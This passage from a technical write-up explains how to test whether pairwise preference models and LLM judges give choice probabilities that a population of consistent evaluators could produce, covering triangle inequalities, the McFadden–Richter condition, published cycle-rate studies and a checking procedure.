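Looking for majority cycles is a poor substitute for checking the triangle inequality. If the three shares were drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, a quarter of the draws would contain a majority cycle and a third would fail the inequality. One sixth of the draws with a majority cycle would satisfy the inequality, and three eighths of the draws that failed it would contain no majority cycle. These proportions may differ for a trained model, whose predictions are not uniform draws, but neither check can replace the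 other. Regenwetter and colleagues recommend abandoning the majority criterion as a model of transitive individual preferences, both because of Condorcet's paradox and because the criterion treats a share of 0.51 the same as one of 0.99.

### Longer cycles and missing pairs

The argument extends to a cycle of any length. If a₁ to aₖ are k different responses, a ranking can agree with at most k − 1 of the choices "a₁ over a₂", "a₂ over a₃" and so on up to "aₖ over a₁". The k shares therefore add up to at most k − 1, and their average is at most (k − 1)/k. This limit is 0.75 for four responses and 0.9 for ten, so the shares in a long cycle can be very lopsided and still satisfy the limit.

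When a model predicts a share for every pair, the longer cycles add nothing to the triangle inequalities. For four responses,

p(a,b) + p(b,c) + p(c,d) + p(d,a) = [p(a,b) + p(b,c) + p(c,a)] + [p(a,c) + p(c,d) + p(d,a)] − 1,

because p(c,a) and p(a,c) add up to 1. If each bracket is at most 2, the left side is at most 3. Cutting longer cycles into triangles in the same way gives the general bound. Totschnig and colleagues give an example with six candidates in a ring, where every voter prefers each candidate to the next one round. The ring's six shares add up to 6 when the limit is 5. But there is no need to go all the way round, because voters split evenly between the first candidate and the third, and the triangle of the first three already gives 1 + 1 + 1/2 = 2.5.

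Human raters, by contrast, rarely compare every pair. Sprumont (2024), in *Randomized collective choices based on a fractional tournament*, acknowledges that in practice voters are not consulted on all pairs either. Suppose raters compare a with b, b with c, c with d and d with a, and each time 80% choose the first. No three responses have all been compared with one another, so no triangle inequality applies directly, but the four shares sum to 3.2, which exceeds the cycle's limit of 3. No value for the missing p(a,c) can fix this, because one triangle inequality requires it to be at least 0.6 and the other at most 0.4. A model that reproduces the four labelled shares must therefore violate at least one of these inequalities.

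If the compared pairs contain no cycle, any shares could come from a population of utility-maximising evaluators. One can build such a population by drawing each evaluator's choice on each pair independently, with the observed probabilities. An evaluator's choices then cannot form a cycle, so some complete ranking always agrees with them. Developers often compare many responses with the same baseline and publish the win rates. These comparisons contain no cycle, so any win rates would pass the test. To test consistency, a developer would have to compare some of the responses with each other as well.

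### The McFadden–Richter condition

The triangle and cycle inequalities are cases of a general condition due to McFadden and Richter. Write down any finite list of choices, such as "a over b", with repetitions if desired. Then find the ranking that agrees with as many items on the list as possible. The choice probabilities are rationalizable by a population if and only if, for every such list, the shares of the listed choices add up to no more than that maximum. In symbols, for a list of m choices "xᵢ over yᵢ",

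Σ p(xᵢ, yᵢ) ≤ the largest number of i for which one ranking puts xᵢ above yᵢ.

The list "a over b, b over c, c over a" gives the triangle inequality, with a maximum of 2.

Every population satisfies the condition because the left side is the average number of listed choices that an evaluator makes, and an average cannot exceed the most that any one evaluator could make.

The converse is more surprising, because it means that whenever no population fits the predictions, some list will show this. Stoye (2018), in *Revealed Stochastic Preference*, proves the converse in one paragraph, using the geometry of the polytope. For pairwise choices, the argument is as follows.

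1. If the shares lie outside the polytope, some flat surface separates them from it. This means that one can give each choice a coefficient so that the weighted sum of the observed shares is larger than the weighted sum for any ranking.
2. Since the separation is strict, small changes to the coefficients do no harm, so one can make them all fractions and multiply through to get whole numbers.
3. A negative coefficient on "a over b" can become a positive one on "b over a". Because p(a,b) = 1 − p(b,a), this changes the total for the observed shares and for every ranking by the same amount.
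4. The coefficients are now counts. Putting each choice on the list that many times produces a list that violates the condition.

Infinitely many lists are possible, but Stoye explains that a finite number of essential ones are enough, one for each face of the polytope.

Bhattacharya's restrictions on bonuses belong to the same family. Bhattacharya proves that they are necessary for the McFadden–Richter condition, and for a single pair of responses this takes only one triangle. Let B₁ be response B with a dollar attached, B₀ the same response without it, and A the other response. Every evaluator likes money, so p(B₁,B₀) = 1. The triangle inequality says that

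p(B₁,B₀) + p(B₀,A) + p(A,B₁) ≤ 2,

and substituting 1 for the first term gives p(B₀,A) ≤ p(B₁,A). In other words, adding a dollar to B must not reduce its share. The numeraire makes a single pair of texts testable because it creates extra options whose order everyone agrees on, and the developer knows those shares without asking anyone.

### Six responses

Dridi proved in 1980 that the triangle inequalities are sufficient for up to five responses and insufficient for any larger number, as Doignon and Rexhep (2015) recount in *Primary Facets of Order Polytopes*. Every share must also lie between 0 and 1, which a model's predictions do automatically. Small slates like those in PRISM are therefore easy to check, since four responses have only eight triangle inequalities.

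The following example shows what goes wrong with six responses, labelled a₁, a₂, a₃, b₁, b₂ and b₃. Half of the evaluators choose each a over the b with the same number, and none choose it over either of the other two b's. The table shows the share choosing each a over each b.

| | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| a₂ | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| a₃ | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

The population also splits evenly between any two a's and between any two b's.

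Every triangle inequality holds. Every share is 0, 1/2 or 1, so the shares around a cycle of three responses could sum to more than 2 only if at least two of them were 1. Any two steps in such a cycle are consecutive, so some response would have to lose to one response with certainty and beat another with certainty. No response does both, because only b's win with certainty, and only against a's.

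Yet no population of utility-maximising evaluators could produce these predictions. Suppose an evaluator ranks a₁ above b₁ and a₂ above b₂. Everyone ranks b₁ above a₂ and b₂ above a₁, so this evaluator would rank a₁ above b₁ above a₂ above b₂ above a₁, which is impossible because the ranking is circular. The same is true for any other two of the three pairs. Each evaluator can therefore rank at most one a above its own b, so the shares p(a₁,b₁), p(a₂,b₂) and p(a₃,b₃) can add up to at most 1, but here they add up to 1.5.

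The shares would be rationalizable if one third of evaluators, instead of half, preferred each aᵢ to the bᵢ with the same number. One third of the population could rank b₂ and b₃ at the top, followed by a₁, then b₁, then a₂ and a₃. Within this group, evaluators would split evenly on the order of b₂ and b₃, and on the order of a₂ and a₃. Each of the other two thirds would follow the same pattern with the numbers rotated.

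A trained model's predictions are never exactly 0 or 1, but the example would still fail with slightly less extreme probabilities. McFadden and Richter's restriction applies here to a list of nine choices, made up of the six choices of a b over an a with a different number and the three choices of an a over its own b. A ranking can agree with at most seven of them, but the shares in the example add up to 7.5. If the six certain choices had a probability of 0.95, the total would still be 7.2. The predictions would pass this restriction only if that probability fell to about 0.917 or lower.

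The example also shows that testing a large set of responses in small batches can miss a failure. The predictions for any five of these six responses satisfy the triangle inequalities, so by Dridi's theorem some population could produce them. A developer could therefore test every batch of five, see no failures, and still have predictions for all six that no population could produce. If a batch does fail, however, no population could produce the predictions for the full set.

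Doignon and Rexhep credit the restriction, and its extension to more than three pairs, to two independent groups. These were Cohen and Falmagne, whose unpublished 1978 manuscript presented a counterexample to a conjecture by Marschak, and Grötschel, Jünger and Reinelt, writing in 1985.

All these restrictions assume that evaluators have complete rankings with no ties. Regenwetter and colleagues point out that violating them therefore need not mean that preferences are intransitive. Five options allow 120 strict rankings but 154,303 transitive relations, most of which leave some pairs unranked. Totschnig and colleagues study evaluators who may have no preference between some options and may then choose either. With enough indifference, such evaluators can explain any shares, including those in the six-response example. There, half the population could rank a₁ over a₂ over a₃ and b₁ over b₂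 over b₃, and the other half could reverse both orders, with nobody having a preference between any a and any b. This explanation is weak, because all nine shares in the table then depend on how people choose between options when they have no preference.

### The number of restrictions

Each face of the polytope corresponds to one restriction that the others do not imply. The totals below include the requirements that shares lie between 0 and 1.

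| Responses | Pairs | Rankings | Triangle inequalities | All restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 4 | 6 | 24 | 8 | 20 |
| 5 | 10 | 120 | 20 | 40 |
| 6 | 15 | 720 | 40 | 910 |
| 7 | 21 | 5,040 | 70 | 87,472 |
| 8 | 28 | 40,320 | 112 | at least 488,602,996 |

The last figure comes from *Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows* (Davis-Stober, Doignon and colleagues, 2017), which takes it from a 1996 computation. *Linear ordering polytope*, a page in the online polytope catalogue SMAPO, gives a later, slightly higher count of 488,875,156 for eight responses and conjectures that the list is complete.

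Summarising the list of restrictions is unlikely to help much. According to *Adjacencies on random ordering polytopes and flow polytopes* (Doignon and Saito, 2022), Fishburn and Falmagne showed in 1989 that no finite set of simple conditions is sufficient for every number of responses. The difficulty arises because the data cover only pairs. In 1978, Falmagne found a complete set of explicit conditions for the case where one also knows which response the population would pick from every larger subset.

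Applying the McFadden–Richter condition to a list is also computationally hard, because it requires finding the ranking that agrees with the most items on the list. This is the linear ordering problem, which is NP-hard, so an algorithm that solved it quickly for all sizes would also yield fast algorithms for a large class of problems believed to be intractable. Doignon and Rexhep conclude that a complete list of restrictions whose length grew only polynomially with the number of responses would imply P = NP. *Testing Probabilistic Models of Choice using Column Generation* (Smeulders, Davis-Stober and colleagues, 2018) describes the yes-or-no test as NP-complete, building on a 1977 result by Megiddo.

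These results concern how the problem grows with the number of responses, and an exact test is still possible on a set of moderate size. For eight responses, a developer can ignore the 488 million restrictions and use an ordinary linear program to search for 40,320 non-negative weights, one per ranking, that reproduce the 28 pairwise shares.

Davis-Stober and colleagues shrink the search by treating the population as a flow through a network. For complete rankings, the network can have a node for every subset of the responses and an arrow wherever adding one response turns one subset into another. A route from the empty set to the full set adds the responses one at a time, best first, so each route is a ranking. A population is one unit of flow divided among the routes, and p(a,b) is the total flow on arrows that add a to a subset without b. Eight responses give 1,024 arrows, and so 1,024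 unknowns instead of 40,320. Ten responses give 5,120, but twenty give more than ten million. For larger sets, Smeulders and colleagues add rankings to the calculation only as they are needed.

### Comparisons within prompts

Raters compare only responses to the same prompt, so having thousands of prompts in a preference dataset does not make the polytope any larger. If one population explains the shares for the first prompt and another explains those for the second, a single population can explain both sets of shares.

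1. Draw a ranking of the first prompt's responses from the first population.
2. Independently draw a ranking of the second prompt's responses from the second population.
3. Join them by placing all the first prompt's responses above all the second's.

The result is a complete ranking of every response. If one ranking has weight 0.5 in the first population and another has weight 0.4 in the second, the joined ranking has weight 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Summing the joined weights over all the rankings for the second prompt gives 0.5 again, so the shares within each prompt don't change. The order in step 3 is arbitrary and can't conflict with the data, since nobody compares responses across prompts. Repeating the procedure joins any number of prompts.

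A set of predictions therefore passes exactly when it passes on each prompt separately. The McFadden–Richter condition leads to the same conclusion. A list that mixes choices from two prompts can be split into one list per prompt, and joining the best ranking for each list gives a ranking that is best for both. The mixed list therefore adds no restriction beyond those from the two shorter lists.

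These restrictions do not connect predictions across prompts. A model could predict that 95% of people want the shorter answer to one question and that 95% want the longer answer to an almost identical question, and the predictions would pass. To reject them, a developer would need a further assumption that links tastes across prompts, such as that each evaluator puts a fixed value on brevity. The same text under two prompts counts as two different responses, which is reasonable because a refusal may suit one question and not the other.

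The number of responses per prompt therefore matters more than the number of prompts. A dataset with 100,000 prompts and two responses to each yields 100,000 shares but no restrictions that they could violate, while a single prompt with three responses, all compared with each other, yields two such restrictions.

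## Which preference models can fail, and what has been measured

The check is useful to a developer only if the model's form allows it to fail. A Bradley–Terry model's formula guarantees that it passes on every set of responses, whatever labels it was trained on. A model that reads both responses together can fail, and so can one that gives each response several numbers instead of one.

### Models that cannot fail

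As noted earlier, a population whose utilities are the rewards plus independent Gumbel noise reproduces Bradley–Terry predictions. The proof takes three steps.

1. Give each evaluator the utility U(a) = r(a) + G(a) for response a, where the G's are independent Gumbel draws, and let the evaluator rank the responses by utility. Ties have probability zero, so every evaluator has a complete and transitive ranking.
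2. Let T(a) = e^(−U(a)), so that a higher utility means a smaller T. When G is a Gumbel draw, e^(−G) follows the exponential distribution, which describes the waiting time for a random event. T(a) is then the waiting time for an event that happens at rate e^(r(a)).
3. Of two independent events with rates e^(r(a)) and e^(r(b)), the first happens sooner with probability e^(r(a)) / (e^(r(a)) + e^(r(b))), which equals σ(r(a) − r(b)). So the share of evaluators with U(a) above U(b) is exactly the Bradley–Terry prediction.

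The waiting times also determine the share of evaluators who hold each ranking. Suppose the rewards of a, b and c are log 4, log 2 and 0, so that the rates are 4, 2 and 1. Response a comes first with probability 4/7, and b then comes second with probability 2/3, so 40 out of every 105 evaluators rank a > b > c. The other rankings are a > c > b (20 evaluators), b > a > c (24), c > a > b (10), b > c > a (6) and c > b > a (5). In total, 70 of the 105 evaluators put a above b, which is the two-thirds share the model predicts from a reward difference of log 2.

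Direct preference optimization cannot fail the test either, because its implicit reward is also a single number per response and enters the same formula. That reward is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of the trained model's probability of producing the response to the starting model's.

An average of Bradley–Terry predictions also passes the test, because pooling several populations gives another population. This includes both an ensemble of reward models whose predicted probabilities the developer averages and a model that assigns raters to hidden types with a separate reward for each type. Such an average can contain a majority cycle and still pass, as it would if three reward models each predicted a different one of the three rankings in Condorcet's paradox with high confidence. A majority vote among those three models would fail, as a majority vote among raters does.

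A pass by any of these models is no evidence about the data. Suppose 90% of labels favour response A over B, 90% favour B over C, and 90% favour C over A. No population of utility-maximising evaluators could produce these labels. Yet a Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of labels for each pair predicts one half for every pair, as it does with Condorcet's shares, and so it passes.

### Other link functions

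Some scalar models replace the logistic function with another increasing function F, so that p(a,b) = F(r(a) − r(b)). If F is the distribution function of the difference between two independent draws from one distribution, the argument above still works with noise drawn from that distribution, and the model passes for any number of responses. The probit model, which uses normal noise, is an example.

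For any other increasing F that treats the two responses symmetrically, the model still passes on up to five responses. Label the responses so that r(a) ≥ r(b) ≥ r(c). The gap between a and c is at least as large as the other two gaps, so p(a,c) is at least as large as p(a,b) and p(b,c). This property is called strong stochastic transitivity. It makes p(c,a) at most 1 − p(a,b), and so

p(a,b) + p(b,c) + p(c,a) ≤ 1 + p(b,c) ≤ 2.

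In the reverse cycle, p(b,a) and p(c,b) are each at most one half, so that sum cannot exceed 2 either. Every triangle inequality therefore holds, so by Dridi's theorem a population of utility-maximising evaluators could produce these predictions for any set of up to five alternatives.

With seven responses, a scalar model can fail. Name the responses by their rewards: 0, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7 and 8. Suppose evaluators split evenly when two rewards differ by 3 or less, and all choose the higher one when they differ by 4 or more. Half the population must then make each of these choices:

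- 2 over 4
- 4 over 6
- 6 over 8
- 3 over 6
- 0 over 3
- 3 over 4
- 4 over 7

No evaluator can make two neighbouring choices on this list, counting the last and first as neighbours. Anyone who ranked 2 over 4 and 4 over 6 would have to rank 2 over 6, but everyone ranks 6 over 2. The other neighbouring pairs conflict in the same way. An evaluator can therefore make at most three of the seven choices, so the seven shares can add up to at most 3, but they add up to 3.5.

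The model can fail even without an even split or unanimity. If F rises from 0.50 to 0.53 as the difference goes from 0 to 3, and reaches 0.97 at a difference of 4, the seven shares add up to at least 3.29. Each of the seven clashes depends on a choice that at most 3% of evaluators now make the other way, which raises the limit from 3 to no more than 3.21. The shares still exceed the limit, so the model fails. These two arguments do not settle the case of six responses. A developer who uses an unusual link should therefore run the check on larger sets, although few would choose a link with such a sudden step.

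### Models that can fail

The most direct way to build a pairwise preference model is to put the prompt and both responses into one input. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes two versions. One adds a classifier to the end of a language model. The other prompts the language model to say which of two summaries is better and takes the prediction from the score it gives to an answer token. Either design can violate any of the restrictions. The prediction can also change when the responses swap places, and then p(a,b) is not well defined until the developer combines the two orders. The number of evaluations also grows quickly. Scoring 20 responses takes 20 evaluations with a scalar model, but comparing every pair takes 190 with this kind of model, or 380 in both orders.

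A language-model judge, a general-purpose model prompted to pick the better response, has the same freedom. Its probabilities describe how often or how confidently a single model picks a response, so the "population" in this test is a mixture of rankings that could reproduce those probabilities. This matters when developers train on the judge's verdicts instead of raters' choices.

The general preference model of Zhang and colleagues avoids both the order problem and the quadratic cost. It gives each response a vector instead of a single reward. With two coordinates, the score of a = (a₁, a₂) against b = (b₁, b₂) is

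a₁b₂ − a₂b₁,

and the logistic function turns a multiple of this score into a probability. Swapping the responses flips the sign, so p(a,b) and p(b,a) always add up to 1. The score is therefore called skew-symmetric. If every response has 1 as its second coordinate, the score is a₁ − b₁ and the model is Bradley–Terry. Otherwise it can go round in circles. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with enough coordinates, such scores can reproduce any set of log-odds, which includes the log-odds of shares that no population could produce.

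The simplest example is three vectors of length 1, pointing 120 degrees apart. The score for two such vectors is the sine of the angle from the first to the second, and the sine of 120 degrees is 0.866. If the model multiplies scores by a scale s, each step of the cycle has probability σ(0.866s). The triangle inequality allows at most two thirds per step, which is σ(log 2), so s can be at most 0.693/0.866, or about 0.80.

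| Scale s | Share at each step | Sum of the three | Could a population produce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.607 | 1.82 | Yes |
| 0.80 | 0.667 | 2.00 | Yes, just |
| 1 | 0.704 | 2.11 | No |
| 10 | 0.9998 | 3.00 | No |

At a scale of 0.5, the population can have 27% of evaluators holding each of the rankings a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b, and 6% holding each of the three reverse rankings. All four rows predict the same winner for every pair and differ only in the model's confidence, which determines whether it passes. A benchmark that counts correct winners would therefore give all four the same score.

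In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues divide the score by 0.1 during training, giving a scale of 10. A factor that depends on the prompt can raise or lower this scale. That factor would have to be about 0.08 or less to keep this cycle within the limit.

A large scale can also cause a failure without a majority cycle. Let b lie 80 degrees from a, and c 80 degrees beyond b. At a scale of 10, the model predicts that 99.99% choose a over b and 99.99% choose b over c. The angle from a to c is 160 degrees, whose sine is 0.342, so the model predicts that only 96.8% choose a over c. The majorities are transitive, but in any population of utility maximisers at least 99.98% would have to choose a over c.

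Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that, with two coordinates, the design also cannot represent a response that beats every member of a cycle. In the example above, a fourth vector would have to lie less than half a turn from all three of the others in the same direction, and no point on the circle does. Their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model therefore adds an ordinary difference in rewards to the skew-symmetric score. Such a model can pass even when its cyclic part alone would fail. For example, the shares in the cycle with a scale of 1 add up to 2.11. If a, b and c are also given rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the shares become 0.866, 0.866 and 0.243, which add up to 1.98, just under the limit of 2. A cyclic term in the formula therefore does not prove a violation, and a developer still has to check the predictions.

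These models score higher than Bradley–Terry on some benchmarks. On RewardBench, a collection of tests for reward models, Zhang and colleagues report an average of 82.3%, against 74.9% for a Bradley–Terry model built on the same small language model. With a larger base model, the scores were 91.9% and 90.6%. These results provide little evidence about whether people's choices violate the restrictions, because a more flexible formula can fit separate pairs better for many reasons unrelated to cycles.

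The test on cyclic data is more direct, but it used artificial cycles. The responses had separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, and the quality that decided the winner changed from one pair to the next. On four such datasets, the general preference model predicted every held-out comparison correctly, while Bradley–Terry models got between 50% and 63% right. No ranking can get more than two thirds of the choices in a three-way cycle right, so the Bradley–Terry models were not far below the best score they could achieve. The experiment confirms that the general preference model can learn preferences that no population of utility-maximising evaluators could hold, but it gives no reason to think that raters have such preferences.

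### What the published cycle rates count

Most measurements of consistency count cycles. The practice goes back to the statisticians Kendall and Smith, who used the number of circular triples to test a judge's reliability (*Can LLMs Rank?*, 2026). The best-known study of language-model judges is *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used the 805 instructions of AlpacaEval, a benchmark that ranks chatbots by comparing their answers, and chose four sets of three chatbots. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo judged the answers. Each judge saw every pair twice in each order, and the researchers averaged its probabilities.

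Xu and colleagues report non-transitivity for 4.0% to 8.5% of instructions with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge and 20.9% to 22.9% with GPT-3.5-Turbo, but most of these cases are not cycles. They treat any probability between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie, and they count a triple as non-transitive if, for example, a ties with b, b ties with c, and a beats c. When they drop the tie band, so that only true cycles count, the rates fall to similar levels for the two judges, 0.2% to 2.9% for GPT-4-Turbo and 0.2% to 2.0% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. For more than 96% of instructions, GPT-3.5-Turbo's verdict on at least one pair changed with the order of the answers, so its averaged probabilities cluster around one half and many count as ties.

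GPT-4-Turbo's highest cycle rate was 2.9% (23 cycles), on the set in which the three chatbots were about equally good. In 22 of those 23 cycles, swapping the order of the answers changed the judge's verdict on at least one pair. Asking the judge to reason before answering made it less sensitive to order but doubled the number of cycles to 47.

The same study's measure of "soft non-transitivity" is even weaker evidence against a population of consistent evaluators. It compares each probability with the one that a Bradley–Terry model would infer from the other two pairs. Averaged over all instructions, GPT-4-Turbo tied with GPT-4o at 0.50, GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus at 0.68, and GPT-4-Turbo beat Claude 3 Opus at 0.72. Bradley–Terry would predict 0.68 for the last pair, so Xu and colleagues describe the result as a subtle violation of transitivity. But with the last pair reversed, the probabilities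 round the triangle are 0.50, 0.68 and 0.28. Their sum is 1.46, which is between 1 and 2, so a population of consistent evaluators could have produced them.

In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) assembled 1.3 million human comparisons of long answers to questions and tested three judges for cycles. They found cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4-Scout and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5-flash. These rates are not shares of all triples, because they exclude triples in which one answer wins both of its comparisons in a way that makes the third irrelevant. A judge that flipped coins would form a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but in at least a third of those that remain. Jahan and colleagues also ran each comparison three times and kept the majority verdict, which can create cycles when a judge's choices vary from run to run. If each step of a cycle has a true probability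 of two thirds, single verdicts form a cycle 33% of the time and majorities of three do so 42% of the time, even though a population of utility-maximising evaluators could produce those two-thirds probabilities.

The meaning of a cycle rate therefore depends on how p(a,b) is defined for the judge. If a developer uses only a fixed verdict on each pair, every p(a,b) is 0 or 1, and a cycle among three responses is the same as a violation of the triangle inequality. Jahan and colleagues ran the judges at their least random setting, so if their verdicts are treated as fixed, the reported figures are close to violation rates for the triples they kept. If p(a,b) is a probability, a majority cycle and a violation can each occur without the other, as earlier examples showed.

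For fresh, independent verdicts on each pair, there is an exact relationship. Call the three shares x, y and z, and their sum S. The probability of a cycle in either direction is

xyz + (1 − x)(1 − y)(1 − z) = 1 − S + (xy + yz + zx) ≤ 1 − S + S²/3.

The triangle inequality and its mirror image require S to be between 1 and 2, so the right-hand side is at most one third. An expected cycle rate above one third would therefore prove that some triple fails, but a rate of one third or less is compatible with passing or failing. Condorcet's three evaluators give a rate of one third and pass, while the shares 0.99, 0.99 and 0.03 give a rate of 3% and fail. A judge that forms cycles in 3% of triples could pass on every triple or fail on every triple.

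Results on later judges suggest that strict cycles have become rare. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) tested six judges, including GPT-5.4-mini, on 200 school texts that teachers had compared for readability and 200 student essays with human grades. The study gave each judge every pair in both orders and counted a verdict that changed with the order as a tie. The rate of strict cycles was 0.0% for all six judges on both datasets.

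Brocai and Becker sort the remaining inconsistencies by type, which makes it possible to work out how many break the triangle inequality. If one counts a changed verdict as a share of one half, there are two patterns to consider:

- **Two ties and a win** (a ties with b, b ties with c, a beats c). Going round the triangle, the shares are 1/2, 1/2 and 0. They add up to 1, which is allowed. Half the population could rank b, a, c and the other half a, c, b.
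- **Two wins and a tie** (a beats b, b beats c, a ties with c). The shares are 1, 1 and 1/2. They add up to 2.5, which no population could produce.

The harmless pattern accounts for nearly all the cases, between 3.6% and 29.3% of triples. The harmful one made up 0.9% or less in eleven of the twelve combinations and 4.9% in the other, the small model GPT-5.4-nano on the student essays. A judge with unstable verdicts can easily pass the test. The smallest Gemma model kept the same verdict on only 22% of the reading texts when they swapped places and had the second-highest rate of inconsistent triples, yet none of its recorded triples broke the inequality.

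Brocai and Becker argue that we should expect a sensible judge to be inconsistent on close pairs, because a Bradley–Terry model also gives such pairs nearly even odds. The same reasoning applies to cycles, which are most common among responses of similar quality, where the shares are near one half and the triangle inequality is furthest from being violated.

More capable models also seem to be more consistent when choosing their own tasks. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had twenty models choose between pairs of tasks and then carry out the one they chose. The more capable models' choices formed fewer cycles. Several models also strongly tended to favour the task in a particular position. Because the models were choosing what to do, these results are only indirect evidence about how they would judge two responses.

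### When one ranking is not enough

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven open-weight models to compare 50 items in each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, which of two people to sacrifice in a runaway-car dilemma, which American city is larger, and which isotope has the longer half-life. They gave each model all 1,225 pairs in a task many times, in both orders and under four wordings.

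Chawla and colleagues measure how far the choices depart from strong stochastic transitivity. If a usually beats b and b usually beats c, then a should beat c at least as often as a beats b and at least as often as b beats c. Any shortfall is a deficit. Sampling error produces some deficit even in a model with one noisy score per item. To estimate how much, they fitted an increasing curve that predicts how often one item is chosen over another from the difference between their average win rates, then simulated 1,000 datasets from it. The observed deficits were larger than the simulated ones in nearly every case, and the excess remained when they analysed one wording and one order at a time. Average win rates only approximate the unknown scores, and do so well mainly when the scores are close together, but the result held across very different tasks.

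Chawla and colleagues conclude that no "random utility model" can explain the choices, but by this they mean only models with one score per item plus independent, identically distributed noise. Their result does not rule out random utility models in the economists' sense, which allow a population of evaluators with different rankings. For example, if 90% choose a over b, 90% choose b over c and 80% choose a over c, the deficit is 0.1, and no single score with an increasing link can fit these shares. A population in which 80% rank the items a, b, c, 10% rank them b, c, a and 10% rank them c, a, b fits them exactly.

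The alternative they propose is also a population, a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry models, each of which sometimes predicts 50/50 instead of using its scores. A Bradley–Terry model with equal rewards also predicts 50/50, so the mixture is an average of Bradley–Terry models and cannot fail the check. In most cases, it predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry model. This is some evidence that a population could explain the choices, but it doesn't show that one fits them exactly. Their data could be used to test this directly, since 50 items make 19,600 triples, each with two triangle inequalities.

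The number of rankings the mixture needed varied widely. On the runaway-car dilemmas, it needed one for Gemma 4 31B and nearly five for DeepSeek-R1 14B, where five was the most the method allowed. Human answers to the same dilemmas needed about three. The largest human group, with 59% of the weight, protected children and pregnant women, and another, with 26%, protected high-status people such as doctors and executives. These groups seem to reflect a real difference in values, but a language model's multiple rankings may reflect confusion, which a mixture can describe just as well. On city sizes, where there is a right answer, DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver third in two of its rankings and forty-first in the most important one.

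None of these studies reports the triangle sums for a trained pairwise preference model or for the judges' probabilities. The figures derived from Brocai and Becker come closest, and they cover language models' verdicts on school texts and essays.

### Cycles removed before training

Developers sometimes deal with cycles in the labels before training a preference model. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a family of reward models and the pipeline behind their training data, acknowledges that human preferences are often intransitive. The pipeline looks for groups of similar prompts and responses with conflicting labels. If the raw labels form cycles that contradict a trusted reward model aligned with human judgments, it corrects those labels or gives them less weight. Developers then train a Bradley–Terry model on the resulting data.

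This treatment doesn't change the result of the check for the Bradley–Terry model, which would pass anyway. But it matters for models that allow cycles, which the Skywork developers point out could be trained on the same curated data. Suppose, in a simplified case, that one rater labels each pair in a triple of responses, and the developer discards the triple whenever the three labels form a cycle. Every remaining triple agrees with a ranking, so the shares calculated from those triples are an average of rankings. They therefore pass the check for those three responses no matter how the raters chose.

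If the true shares were 0.9 at every step of a three-step cycle, they would add up to 2.7, above the limit of 2. Discarding cyclic triples would remove 73% of the data and leave shares of 0.63, which add up to 1.9. A pairwise preference model that learned the remaining labels perfectly would pass the test, and the developer would have no sign that the original choices had failed it.

The same filter also distorts labels from perfectly consistent raters. When each label comes from a different person, Condorcet's population produces a cycle a third of the time. Discarding those cycles lowers the majority shares from 0.67 to 0.56, which makes the population look more evenly divided than it is. Skywork's pipeline is more selective, since it acts only where the cycle contradicts the trusted model. Even so, a pass on curated labels reflects the trusted model's predictions as well as the raters'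 judgments. A developer needs the uncorrected labels to test whether the raters' choices could come from a rational population.

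## Running the check on a trained model

To check a pairwise preference model, a developer needs some prompts and several responses to each. Human labels are unnecessary, because the check concerns only the model's predictions. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the prompts and responses.
2. Query the model on every pair in both orders, and record how much the order matters.
3. Add up the shares around every triple.
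4. Find the population whose choice probabilities come closest to the predictions.
5. Report the distance to that population, the worst triples and the population itself.

### Choosing prompts and responses

The result applies only to the kind of responses the developer tests. A developer who plans to train a language model against the predictions should therefore sample responses from that model as well as from the preference dataset. In *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the language model writes a group of responses to each prompt, and a general preference model scores them against one another. The check can use the same groups.

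Responses from one language model tend to be alike, though, so many predicted shares will be near one half, and a triple whose shares are all near one half cannot fail. The developer can also hand-pick a second sample of responses likely to produce violations, such as a short accurate answer, a long one with a mistake, and a friendly one that covers half the question. The developer should report the two samples separately, since the violation rate on hand-picked responses is not an estimate of the rate during training.

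Larger sets of responses can reveal failures that triples miss, but they require more queries. Comparing every pair in both orders takes 6 queries for three responses and 90 for ten. A reasonable plan is to estimate how often triples fail by testing three responses on each of several thousand prompts, and to test ten or more responses on each of a few hundred prompts.

### Measuring the order gap

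For a model whose predictions can depend on the order of the responses, let f(a,b) be the predicted share choosing a when a comes first. If order made no difference, f(a,b) and f(b,a) would add up to 1. The order gap is the amount by which they miss:

gap = |f(a,b) + f(b,a) − 1|.

Developers often average the two orders, which gives p(a,b) = [f(a,b) + 1 − f(b,a)]/2. The average can hide a large gap. Suppose a model predicts, for any two of three responses, that 80% of evaluators will choose whichever comes first. The gap is 0.6 for every pair, but the triangle sum depends on which response the developer puts first in each pair.

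| Arrangement | p(a,b) | p(b,c) | p(c,a) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabetical (a before b, b before c, a before c) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Circular (a before b, b before c, c before a) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Average of both orders | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Only the circular arrangement exceeds the limit of 2. The averages match what we would expect from three equally good responses, even though the content of the responses has no effect on these predictions.

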